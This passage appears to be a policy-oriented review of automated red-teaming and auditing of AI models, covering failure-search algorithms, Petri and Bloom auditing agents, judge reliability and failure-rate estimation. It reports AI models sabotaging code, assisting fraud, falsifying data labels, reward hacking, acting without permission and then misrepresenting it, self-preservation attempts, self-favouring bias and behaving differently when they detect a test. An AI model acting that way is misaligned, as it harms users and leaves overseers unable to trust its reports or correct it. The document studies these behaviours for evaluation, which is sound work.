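The reply probably suits legislators best, since they rarely decide the same technical question twice and have little reason to learn a tool. A regulator that expects a company to dispute its findings will want staff who can rerun the test. Underwriters are harder to judge because none of these studies lists one among its participants. They make similar decisions many times a year, so learning a tool might be worthwhile, but they could also buy the service from a specialist.

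An intermediary cannot make every decision. Legislators, for example, have to choose whether the law should compare an image generator's pictures with the actual workforce or with an even split.

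## Experiments with automated search for failures

Someone has to choose which inputs an audit will try, and there are usually far more than people could test by hand. A prompt with six gaps and ten possible words for each has a million versions. In the experiments by Sagar and colleagues, Stable Diffusion took about 1.5 seconds per picture, so drawing each version once would take 17 days, and drawing each one in 21 different scenes would take a year. Conversations vary even more, because every reply allows new questions. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argues that the range of behaviours to check now far exceeds what researchers can test manually.

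Researchers have tried two kinds of automated search. Some programs learn by trial and error which inputs cause failures, while others use one language model to write tests for another.

### How a program learns to find failures

The search by Sagar and colleagues needs a score for the model's output, m(y), and a score for the output a person specified, m(y_human). The gap between the two scores, under a particular set of input features C, is the discrepancy Δ. The model fails if

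Δ(m(y_human), m(y) | C) > ε

where ε is a tolerance of zero or more. For a program that classifies photographs, the specified output is the correct label. For a program that summarises text, it is a summary written by a person, and the score (BLEU) measures how far the wording overlaps. An image generator has no single correct picture, so people's ratings take its place. Sagar and colleagues give no value of ε for that experiment.

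The next step is to choose the concept space, the set of features that the search may vary. For three image classifiers, Sagar and colleagues varied rotation, darkness and colour saturation, which gave 125 combinations. For two summarisers, they used 16 kinds of edit, such as adding misspellings or changing verb tenses. For Stable Diffusion, they used the 27 combinations of attribute, profession and place, each of which fits into any of 21 base prompts.

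The program then learns by reinforcement learning. It tries a combination, receives a reward that is higher for worse failures, and adjusts its search strategy, the rule by which it picks its next test. With the classifiers, the reward was −1 for a correct answer and K × ln(p / (1 − p)) for a wrong one, where p is the classifier's confidence and K is a constant. This formula rewarded confident mistakes most. A mistake made with 90% confidence earned about 2.2K and one made with 60% confidence about 0.4K. A mistake made with less than 50% confidence earned a negative reward, although it is equally a failure under the definition.

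It can search in two ways. In wide search, which Sagar and colleagues call macroscopic, the program can jump to any combination. At the start of training all its choices are random, and at the end 60% still are, so that it keeps visiting new areas. In local, or microscopic, search it starts from a known combination and makes small changes, such as darkening the picture slightly, to find where failures begin. After each change it updates Q(s, a), its estimate of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s:

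new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, max Q(s′, a′) is the best estimate available from the new situation, γ discounts later rewards and α sets how far one result moves the estimate. For classifiers, a separate penalty of five points per step favours the shortest route to a failure. When Sagar and colleagues ran the local search, darkness contributed most to failures.

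Local search suits features that vary by degree, such as a picture's brightness. It doesn't suit categories such as profession, because the program has no usable measure of whether "scientist" is closer to "professor" or to "artist". For Stable Diffusion, Sagar and colleagues define rewards only for wide search, so they did not demonstrate local search on the one model whose failures they discuss in terms of discrimination law.

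After the search, the program converts its estimate for each combination, Q, into a probability, which is exp(Q) divided by the sum of exp(Q) over all combinations. It then maps the failures in a three-dimensional plot, where a point's colour shows its average probability and its size shows how consistent the results were.

The colours are easy to misread, because the formula depends only on differences between estimates. Two combinations with estimates of 3 and 2 get probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do two with estimates of 13 and 12, although the second pair fails far more badly. A good model and a poor one could therefore have identical maps, which would be a problem for a regulator deciding whether a product is acceptable, though perhaps not for an engineer deciding what to repair first.

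### One prompt through the loop

One of the 21 base prompts describes someone "analyzing data on a computer" and has gaps for an attribute, a profession and a place. Suppose the program fills them with "distinctive", "artist" and "research center", and a person rates the picture Stable Diffusion generates 8 out of 10 for bias and 7 for quality (invented figures). The reward is the product, 56. The program raises its estimate for this combination and becomes more likely to choose it again, perhaps with a base prompt about gardening or yoga. Sagar and colleagues collected 1,000 such ratings over 100 rounds of training, and 50 people took part in their survey.

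If the combination is a peak on the map, a person looks at the sample pictures and decides whether the failure matters. To repair it, the engineers add the same three words to all the base prompts to make the balanced set of DALL-E 3 pictures. They train Stable Diffusion on that set using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones. They can then run the search again to see where the peak has moved.

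The scoring has several weaknesses. Sagar and colleagues wanted to find combinations with the worst quality and the most bias, but they multiply the two ratings and describe 10 as the highest for both. If 10 means a good picture, the reward is highest for well-made biased pictures and low for bad ones.

The raters also scored one picture at a time, so they would miss an imbalance between men and women that shows up only across many pictures. One picture of a male artist isn't a failure, but eighty men in a hundred pictures of artists might be.

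A cheaper version of the reward uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. The reward is 100 × (1 − similarity), so a picture that does not fit its prompt gets a high reward. But a picture of a man and a picture of a woman fit the word "scientist" equally well, so this reward is a poor measure of gender bias. Sagar and colleagues concluded that CLIP could stand in for human raters because the two led to similar search strategies and nearly the same spread of rewards. However, two sets of rewards can have the same spread while giving high scores to different pictures.

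### What the 2024 counts measured

Sagar and colleagues compared the learned search with random search and with four simple rules, most of which returned to places that had already produced failures. For each method, they reported a "count", where higher was better, and an entropy, where lower was better.

| Model tested | Combinations | Count: random search | Count: best simple rule | Count: learned search | Entropy: random | Entropy: learned |
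|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (classifier) | 125 | 33 | 44 | 499 | 6.92 | 5.69 |
| ResNet (classifier) | 125 | 22 | 22 | 153 | 6.79 | 5.88 |
| EfficientNet (classifier) | 125 | 13 | 22 | 109 | 6.79 | 5.99 |
| BART (summariser) | 16 | 35 | 42 | 109 | 3.87 | 3.20 |
| T5 (summariser) | 16 | 33 | 35 | 83 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Stable Diffusion | 27 | 31 | 28 | 85 | 4.32 | 3.65 |

Sagar and colleagues took the counts to mean that the learned search discovers more failures. They don't define "count" in the paper or its appendix, but it cannot mean distinct failing combinations, because the counts of 499 and 85 exceed the 125 and 27 possible combinations. The counts must include repeats of the same combination, though perhaps with different photographs or base prompts.

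The figures are probably not totals either. AlexNet classifies only 56.5% of ordinary test photographs correctly, so 1,000 random tests should produce hundreds of failures rather than 33. Each figure is probably the number of failures at the single combination where the method recorded the most. In a later paper, the same researchers label the corresponding row "Max Count". If so, the learned search reached its most frequent failure in AlexNet 15 times as often as random search reached its own, which does not mean that it found 15 times as many failures in total.

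Entropy measures how evenly a method's picks are spread over the combinations. It is zero if the method always picks the same one, and log₂(n) bits if it picks all n equally often. Random search on AlexNet came close to the maximum of 6.97 bits for 125 combinations. The learned search had an entropy of 5.69 bits, equivalent to picking evenly among about 52 combinations. If "count" does mean the highest count, the two measures overlap heavily, since both mostly show how far the search concentrated on a few combinations.

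The comparison with simple rules was also uneven, because the rules chose which type of photograph, article or base prompt to return to, while the learned search chose which combination of changes to apply. A fairer comparison would have used a rule that counted the failures for each combination and returned to the one with the most. That rule might have done as well as the neural network, at least with 27 combinations.

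So few combinations hardly needed a search. Stable Diffusion's 27 combinations and 21 base prompts make 567 prompts. The generator could have made one picture for each prompt in under 15 minutes, or 100 for each in about a day. People could not have rated all those pictures, but a program could have labelled each one as showing a man or a woman, much as Gupta and Brown did with their 8,000. Sagar and colleagues also ran the search on a space of 15,625 combinations and found that computing time grew less than exponentially. Automated search makes more sense at that size, but the timing does not show how much of the landscape the program covered.

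The evidence for repair is stronger. Besides lowering the ratio of men to women from 1.65 to 1.16, retraining cut the number of pictures too unclear to label by 43%. An engineer could use that result without knowing what "count" meant. Repair also changed how the other models failed. BART's main weakness changed from deleted words to repeated ones, and T5's from repeated words to missing punctuation. Sagar and colleagues expected this and suggest repeating the process until the user can accept the remaining failures.

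### Concentrated search and broad search

In October 2024 the same team published a follow-up, *LLM-Assisted Red Teaming of Diffusion Models* (Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake, 2024), in which the language model GPT-4o wrote the base prompts and scored the pictures. The new prompts contained 1,310 different words, compared with 61 in the old ones. The score measured how inaccurately a picture matched its prompt. The paper reports exactly the same improvement in the ratio of men to women, and the same fall in unclear pictures, as the earlier one. Since the prompts, scoring and training settings had all changed, these are probably the earlier figures repeated rather than a second confirmation.

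The main addition was a comparison of three learning algorithms. The deep Q-network (DQN), used in the first paper, mostly picks the action with the highest estimated value. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and advantage actor-critic (A2C) learn a probability for each action and sample from them, so they tend to try more actions.

| Algorithm | Highest count | Entropy (bits) | Same as an even spread over | Total reward | Worst combination it found |
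|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 812 | 1.67 | 3 combinations | 362,130 | Visionary mathematician, research center |
| A2C | 47 | 5.60 | 49 combinations | 437,238 | Dynamic mathematician, research center |
| PPO | 26 | 5.95 | 62 combinations | 444,624 | Visionary entrepreneur, think tank |

These entropies mean little without the number of combinations, which appears to be 64, though the appendix is confusing on this point. It lists 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations as the input to a screening step and 9 × 10 × 10 = 900 as the output. Screening removes words, so the labels are almost certainly swapped. The paper also identifies each algorithm's worst failure by three index numbers, none higher than 3, which fits four words per list numbered from zero.

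Choosing uniformly at random among 64 combinations gives an entropy of 6 bits. PPO's 5.95 is almost the same, so even after training it spread its tests nearly as evenly as random choice would. A2C was only slightly more selective. The follow-up has no row for random search, so readers can't tell whether either algorithm found anything that random choice would have missed.

DQN also earned about 19% less reward than PPO, assuming all three algorithms ran the same number of tests, which the paper does not state. Since DQN spent most of its tests on one combination, that combination was probably a milder failure than average. DQN seems to have settled early on a failure that was good enough and stopped searching for worse ones.

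Debugging and auditing require different things from a search. In the first paper, Sagar and colleagues count low entropy as a success because a sharp peak means the program has higher confidence in its discovery. In the follow-up, they recommend PPO and A2C for finding varied failures, and say that DQN may need several independent runs to find more than one. A recurring failure is useful to an engineer because it is easy to reproduce and shows whether a repair has worked, but a legislator who wants to know how general a problem is would learn much less from 812 hits on one combination.

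The three algorithms also identified three different combinations as the worst. An engineer could repair all three in turn, but an insurer who received only one of the maps would have no reason to suspect that the others differed.

The screening step adds a further risk for auditors. Before the search begins, the program tries the combinations with a sample of prompts, adds up the rewards for each word and drops words that score below average. This saves effort, but a word that produces failures in only one combination may have a low total and be dropped, even though the map was originally meant to find failures that depend on a particular combination. If screening reduced 900 combinations to 64, it removed 93% of them from the later map.

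### One model sets tasks for another

In the searches by Sagar and colleagues, people decided in advance which words could vary. Automated Capability Discovery (ACD) removes that step by having one language model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject" (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025, *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*).

The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks and proposes a new kind of task. It writes the task as computer code, with instructions, specific examples and a method of scoring. If there is one right answer, the code checks for it exactly; otherwise, GPT-4o judges the response. The scientist then compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new". The subject attempts each remaining task several times. The program records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds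 and a failure if it consistently fails.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks in 25 groups, from legal interpretation to puzzles. Each task cost about 10 cents. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed an exercise that combined reversing a sentence with replacing "dog" with "cat". About a fifth of new proposals still passed the filter at the end, so the exploration was far from complete.

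Lu and colleagues checked the tasks and scores with an online survey. Participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automated scores agreed fairly well with the participants' own, with an F1 of 0.86 out of a possible 1. F1 combines the share of reported successes that were real with the share of real successes that were reported. The automated scores were slightly too high, and they agreed less with participants' scores on tasks that participants rated very difficult, where a non-specialist reader would most need help.

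One of the highlighted successes illustrates the problem, because the task looks faulty and the answer confused, yet both passed. The task describes three views of a solid object and asks what it is. Read literally, the front view makes the object seven units tall, while the side view makes it five. GPT-4o answered with a pyramid three units high whose total height is five, and Lu and colleagues present this as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

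The choice of scientist also affects the results. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as scientist, with the same subject, it produced 2,873 tasks in 46 groups. Many were more abstract than GPT-4o's, such as designing a language for an underwater species that communicates by echolocation. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using several scientists. A legislature would also have to ask whether such tasks are relevant to a law.

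ACD can write its own report, with an overview, success rates and notable examples. This is closer to something a busy reader could use than a three-dimensional plot is. The report on GPT-4o gives an overall success rate of 87.57% and suggests that the model could be useful in legal research and drafting. But the success rate depends on which tasks GPT-4o generated, and the suggestion about legal work is based on exercises that GPT-4o also generated itself. Lu and colleagues advise using ACD to supplement existing tests, not replace them.

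### Auditing agents

More recent tools test how models behave over a whole conversation or a long task. The most widely used is probably Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher writes a short "seed instruction" describing a situation to explore. An auditor model then plays the user and makes up the setting, including emails, files and the results of any software tools. It can also go back to an earlier point and try a different approach. A judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception or excessive agreement with the user. One seed quoted in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* tells the auditor to play somebody near the start of a manic episode and see whether the model being tested will support irrational or destructive plans.

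In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 leading models. Some models tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders when they had broad powers and found something suspicious in a company's files. They sometimes did this even when the supposed offence was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Few people would have thought to include that case in a fixed test, which is a good argument for open-ended exploration. Anthropic found that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5's. It called the results provisional and noted that Sonnet often speculated about whether it was being tested, which complicated the comparison.

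By January 2026, Petri had 181 seeds. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models each ran every seed on each model tested, and three judges scored the resulting 362 transcripts per model. Newer models generally did better than older ones, while Grok 4 stood out for acting without permission and then misrepresenting what it had done. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many seeds could provoke the behaviour being scored, which is "largely arbitrary". The scores can therefore help an engineer check whether a new version has improved, but they do not give policymakers the absolute measure that Hardy and colleagues' interviewees asked for.

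Researchers have kept finding new failures with such tools. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers while acting as autonomous agents. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) lists that study among those that used Petri.

Anthropic built Bloom to measure how often a model shows a particular behaviour that has already been identified, while Petri, a separate tool, is for exploring what a model might do (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025, *Bloom*). The user describes the behaviour. One model interprets the description and writes scenarios, another acts them out with the target, and a judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. This share applies to Bloom's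 own scenarios, which may not resemble real use.

Gupta and colleagues published results for 16 models on four behaviours, including sabotage when instructed, attempts at self-preservation and a model's bias in favour of itself. Bloom ranked four Claude models on this bias in the same order as an earlier Anthropic test. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more time to reason reduced the bias, mostly because the model identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option.

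### How far to trust the automated judges

Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. These correlations are good, but with only 40 transcripts the figure for Opus could plausibly lie between about 0.74 and 0.92. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge refining the judge's instructions by correcting mistakes these two models made, which would have helped both models in the test.

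The researchers then tested Bloom as a whole on models with known faults. They gave Claude models hidden instructions to behave in ten odd ways, such as forming inappropriate emotional bonds, and Bloom distinguished nine of them from the ordinary versions. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model displayed about as much. This is better evidence than agreement between judges, because the researchers knew what Bloom ought to find. But planted behaviour may be easier to detect than a fault that developed by accident.

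The results of that experiment depended heavily on which model did the auditing. For one of the odd behaviours, in which the audited model's replies grew increasingly peppy, most auditor models produced a gap of about six points between the altered and ordinary versions, but GPT-5 produced a gap of only one. An insurer who received only the GPT-5 audit might have concluded that there was nothing to find.

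The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used an extended version of Petri to test whether four models would secretly sabotage AI safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). The judge flagged a small share of cases. Staff reviewed some of these by hand, and all the ones they reviewed were false alarms, usually because the model had a reasonable explanation for imperfect work. Because nobody found any real sabotage, the institute had no true cases to use in adjusting the judge and could not measure how many it would miss.

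Audit results can depend on how they are counted. Suppose a model remarks that it seems to be in a test, and the auditor goes back and finds a version of the conversation without the remark. Counting only the final version gives a rate of 0%, counting a remark in any version gives 100%, and averaging the two gives 50%. Souly and colleagues report these measures separately. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), the researchers switched off the auditor's ability to go back, so each audit had only one version to measure.

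A model that detects a test may also behave differently, so even an accurate judge could be scoring unrepresentative behaviour. Souly and colleagues rebuilt much of the setting in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works. On ordinary tasks in this setting, the best model could tell a test from real use only 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Models recognised the tests more easily on the sabotage tasks, partly because the stakes were unusually high. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it.

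Making scenarios more realistic can also lower the score for reasons that are hard to separate. After Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, Claude models mentioned being tested about half as often, but several models also took fewer unrequested actions. Judging from the transcripts, the second drop seemed to occur because the opportunities for misconduct were now less obvious and some models had missed them.

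Slater and colleagues examined this kind of sensitivity in October 2026. They used Petri to test coding agents for three behaviours. The most affected was reward hacking, which here meant using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks. Each combination of auditor and target had about 20 conversations, which three judge models scored from 1 to 10.

Without extra material for the auditor, Grok 4.5 scored 1.7 for reward hacking when GPT-5.6 audited it and 4.8 when another copy of Grok did. Giving the Grok auditor a real codebase for inspiration lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. Giving the GPT-5.6 auditor transcripts of Grok's behaviour on a related benchmark raised the score from 1.7 to 6.1. Most of that increase came from a short summary of the benchmark included with the transcripts, since the summary alone had nearly the same effect. When Slater and colleagues described reward hacking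 in different terms, the effect of the transcripts disappeared.

Comparisons between models were also less stable than a buyer would want. With GPT-5.6 as auditor, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 5.7 for sycophancy (here, supporting a bad code change under pressure) and Grok 4.5 scored 3.4, a fairly clear difference. With the codebase, DeepSeek scored 4.1 and Grok 5.0, although neither model had changed, and the margins of error overlapped.

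The three judges agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.63 and 0.75 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Slater and colleagues used no human judges, so it is unknown how far people would have agreed with the three judges. Slater and colleagues recommend pilot runs with several auditor models before relying on a result. A legislator who is given one number in a briefing can't do these runs or read the transcripts when the scores differ, as an engineer could.

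### Who sets up the search

The claim that one tool could serve everyone is more convincing for the tool's machinery than for its settings, which determine what the tool can find.

| Tool | Who chose what to vary | Who defined failure | Other people who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 search | The researchers | The researchers, using labels, reference summaries or ratings | 50 people rated pictures |
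| October 2024 follow-up | The researchers; GPT-4o wrote base prompts | GPT-4o, on the researchers' instructions | None named |
| Automated Capability Discovery | The scientist model | The scientist model, by code or an automated judge | Online participants checked tasks and scores |
| Petri | Whoever writes the seeds | Whoever sets the judge's scoring dimensions | The UK AI Security Institute used and extended it |
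| Bloom | A model, working from the user's description | The user's description and the score threshold | None named |

Sagar and colleagues accept that somebody who knows the field has to choose the concepts. In their appendix's example, legislators who want to know whether Stable Diffusion complies with anti-discrimination law include professions in the search because they already know that men dominate many of them. Sagar and colleagues hope future AI auditors will learn where failures usually occur, as financial auditors have. That is reasonable, but it means that people must do the hardest part of the audit, choosing the concepts, before the program starts.

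Petri makes it easier to set a new question, because a seed instruction is an ordinary paragraph. A regulator who can't program could write one about a customer asking a bank's chatbot for a refund. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes an even simpler starting point, in which the user names a behaviour such as sycophancy and the program writes the scenarios. But the scenarios then depend on how the models interpret the word. Gupta and colleagues found that when they asked for scenarios about political bias, Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model, while GPT-5's questions were mostly neutral. A legislature would have good reason to object if the choice of supplier affected the political balance of its audit.

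Defining failure is even harder to delegate. Regulators and insurers could write their own definitions in plain English with Petri or Bloom. They would then need examples labelled by their own experts, because an AI judge's scores might match AI researchers' ratings of sycophancy without matching a lawyer's ratings of discrimination.

Anthropic's experience gives mixed support for a single tool. It first built two, and suggested using Petri to find a behaviour and Bloom to measure how widespread it is. It has since combined them in Petri 3.0, where they share an auditor, target and judge. Anthropic has also handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people outside the company will regard the results as neutral. The code is open to governments as well as AI companies.

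No legislator, insurance supervisor or underwriter took part in any of these experiments in that role. The closest participant was the UK AI Security Institute, a public body with no power to regulate AI companies. It found the standard version of Petri often unrealistic, so its staff intercepted the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic, worked out how the product was built and made an imitation. They also wrote the scenarios and read the flagged transcripts themselves. An underwriter or the staff of a legislative committee would have to hire people who could do the same.

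## What a search for failures can say about how often they occur

If an underwriter or a legislative committee did hire such people, a failure they found would show that the model can fail, and probably which words or circumstances make it fail, but not how often that happens in use. Engineers who test aircraft and vehicles treat whether a failure can happen and how often it happens as separate questions.

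Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe how to test systems such as collision-avoidance software in simulation. The tester states a safety property, for example that two aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. A program then varies the disturbances the system meets, such as another aircraft's sudden turn. In the simplest task, falsification, it looks for any sequence of disturbances that breaks the property. A harder task is to find the most likely sequence that does so. The hardest is to estimate the probability of failure, which means adding up the probabilities of all the sequences that break the property:

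P(failure) = Σ p(x) × fail(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that sequence x occurs in the real environment, and fail(x) is 1 if x breaks the property and 0 otherwise. A tester can falsify without knowing p(x), but the other two tasks depend on p(x), which has to come from experts or data.

Corso and colleagues recommend falsification for discovering unknown failures and for finding where a system can operate safely. They consider the failure probability important for acceptance and certification. Similarly, an engineer reading a capability audit can use an example of a failure, and the conditions that produce it, to repair a model, while insurers and often regulators need to know how often the failure occurs.

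The search by Sagar and colleagues is a form of falsification. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) describes a closely related method used in vehicle research, adaptive stress testing, which also uses reinforcement learning but looks for the most likely failures under a stated probability model. The rewards in Sagar and colleagues' search include no such model. They recognise this gap, and give the example of a self-driving car that detects objects equally badly in snow and in rain. If the car will only drive in a tropical city, a person can tell the program after the search to disregard the snow. That works for conditions that never occur, but few people could look at a map of failures and judge whether a condition makes up 1% of uses or 0.01%.

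### A rare fault and a dull one

In a hypothetical example, a search finds that a bank's customer-service assistant usually fails when a customer asks about a refund in two languages at once. The assistant also occasionally misstates a fee when answering ordinary account questions, which make up half of its work.

| | Two-language refund question | Ordinary account question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all uses | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2 |
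| How often the assistant fails on it | 80% | 1% |
| Failures per 100,000 uses | 8 | 500 |
| Total cost if each failure costs $20 | $160 | $10,000 |
| Total cost if each refund failure costs $50,000 | $400,000 | $10,000 |

A program that looks for failures would rank the refund question far above the account question. But if all failures cost the same, the account question does more than 60 times as much damage in total. If a misstated fee costs $20, the refund question does more damage only if each of its failures costs more than $1,250. A failure could easily cost that much if, for instance, the two-language question led the assistant to reveal another customer's account details.

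The share of uses can also change. A customer who discovers that writing in two languages gets an undeserved refund has a reason to do it again and to tell other people. If such messages rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the fault would cause 800 failures per 100,000 uses, even though the assistant had not changed. Past frequency is therefore a poor guide to future frequency for any fault people can exploit for gain.

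### What a clean test rules out

Testers often find no failures at all. Suppose the true failure rate is p, and each test is independent and representative of real use. One test passes with probability 1 − p, and all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. After 3,000 tests with no failures, the bound is about 1 in 1,000, which still allows 100 failures in 100,000 uses.

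For the bank's assistant, 3,000 random tests would find the dull fault about 15 times but would miss the rare one 79% of the time. Bringing the bound down to the rare fault's rate of 8 in 100,000 would take 37,500 tests without a failure.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model in September, contains a real example. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data labels. In 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified none. By the 3/n rule, the rate for that prompt is probably below 0.015%. In 10,000 runs without the explanation, Astra falsified labels 17 times, a rate of 0.17%. The first result was very strong evidence about one prompt, but the failure rate on the same task without the explanation was more than ten times the bound.

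Repeated runs can also make a test look larger than it is. If a tester runs 100 prompts 30 times each, and failure depends mainly on the prompt, the 3,000 results provide little more information than 100 independent tests. The bound would then be closer to 3% than to 0.1%.

The rule does not apply when a search program selects the inputs. If a program tried 3,000 times to make a model fail and never succeeded, that is probably more reassuring than 3,000 ordinary requests without a failure. But nobody can convert that result into a failure rate without knowing how the program's inputs compare with those of real users.

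### Turning search results into a rate

If that comparison is known, testers can reweight the results, a method called importance sampling. They count each failure according to how common its input is in use, p(x), relative to how often the search tried it, q(x):

Estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ fail(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Suppose a search of the bank's assistant runs 5,000 tests on two-language refund questions and finds 4,000 failures, then runs 5,000 on account questions and finds 50. The raw failure rate is 40.5%. But refund questions are half of the tests and only 1 in 10,000 uses, so each refund failure counts as 0.0002 of a failure. Account questions are half of both the tests and the uses, so each account failure counts as 1. The weighted total is 0.8 + 50, or 50.8 failures in 10,000 tests. This is equivalent to 508 per 100,000 uses, the sum of the 8 and the 500 in the table.

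The estimate leaves out the other half of the assistant's work because the search never covered it. If the assistant fails on 2% of the questions in that half, the true figure is about 1,500 per 100,000. Reweighting can correct for inputs that a search included too often or too seldom, but not for inputs it had no chance of including.

Testers also need to know q(x), which is difficult when a program changes its search strategy as it learns. The 2024 search meets both requirements fairly well. Most of its choices stayed random, so each of the 27 combinations for Stable Diffusion always had at least a 2% chance of selection. But Sagar and colleagues did not know p(x). They had no data on how often real users ask for a distinctive artist in a research center, and an outsider with black-box access would not have it either. The firm that runs the product might, and so might a recruiter that keeps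 its prompts. An insurer could ask for those records before selling a contract. Any error in them would directly affect the result. If two-language questions were really 1 in 1,000 uses, for example, the rare fault would cause 80 failures instead of 8.

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the failure probability also accomplishes the other two tasks, finding failures and identifying the most likely one. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) adds that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. Together these are a good argument for one shared tool, but it would be built to estimate how often failures occur, which is what the insurer needs, and the engineer would get examples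 of failures as a by-product. It would also need a believable p(x), the probability of each input, which is easier to write down for the movements of two aircraft than for everything a customer might type.

A language model's answers also vary by chance, so the same prompt can produce a safe answer 9,999 times and a harmful one the next time. Two recent methods reduce the computation needed to estimate how often a prompt produces a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters the model's internal signals to make an unsafe version, collects harmful answers from that version, and reweights them to reflect how likely the original model is to produce them. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model and periodically shift their sampling towards half-written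 answers that seem more likely to end in failure. Both methods use the model's internals, so a black-box auditor cannot apply them, and neither can estimate the share of users who would send the prompt.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The 3/n rule treats each test as a pass or a fail, which discards useful information. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 50 attempts and another that does so once in a billion will both usually pass. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the chance that each prompt produces a harmful answer and call it the elicitation probability.

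They then extrapolate from the worst prompts in a small test. They convert each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it. They can then extend the line to forecast how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set.

To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with results from larger ones. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes and models they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far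 off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. A regulator may not mind a method that errs towards caution, but an insurer that used it would tend to charge too much.

Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would write one exact sentence, which takes little computation but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller trial on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers per prompt and searched them for a telltale word. Their forecasts of whether the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts were correct 75% of the time.

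They also forecast the chance of at least one failure across a whole deployment, which can be high even if every prompt is fairly safe. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. A regulator needs this figure for a harm so serious that one case would be a catastrophe, but it is less useful to an insurer that expects to pay 500 small claims.

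The forecasts assume that later prompts resemble the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. They also did not forecast for deployments more than a thousand times the size of the test, though popular models answer billions of queries a day. They expect the trend to continue at that scale, but checking this would be too expensive.

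### Tests built from real use

A developer with records of real conversations can avoid much of the guesswork about p(x). *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, and another model grades it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast, which the researchers compare with the share in real traffic after release.

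They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For types of misbehaviour that both methods can test and whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance. Across all types, the simulation was right 84% of the time. Its forecast rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

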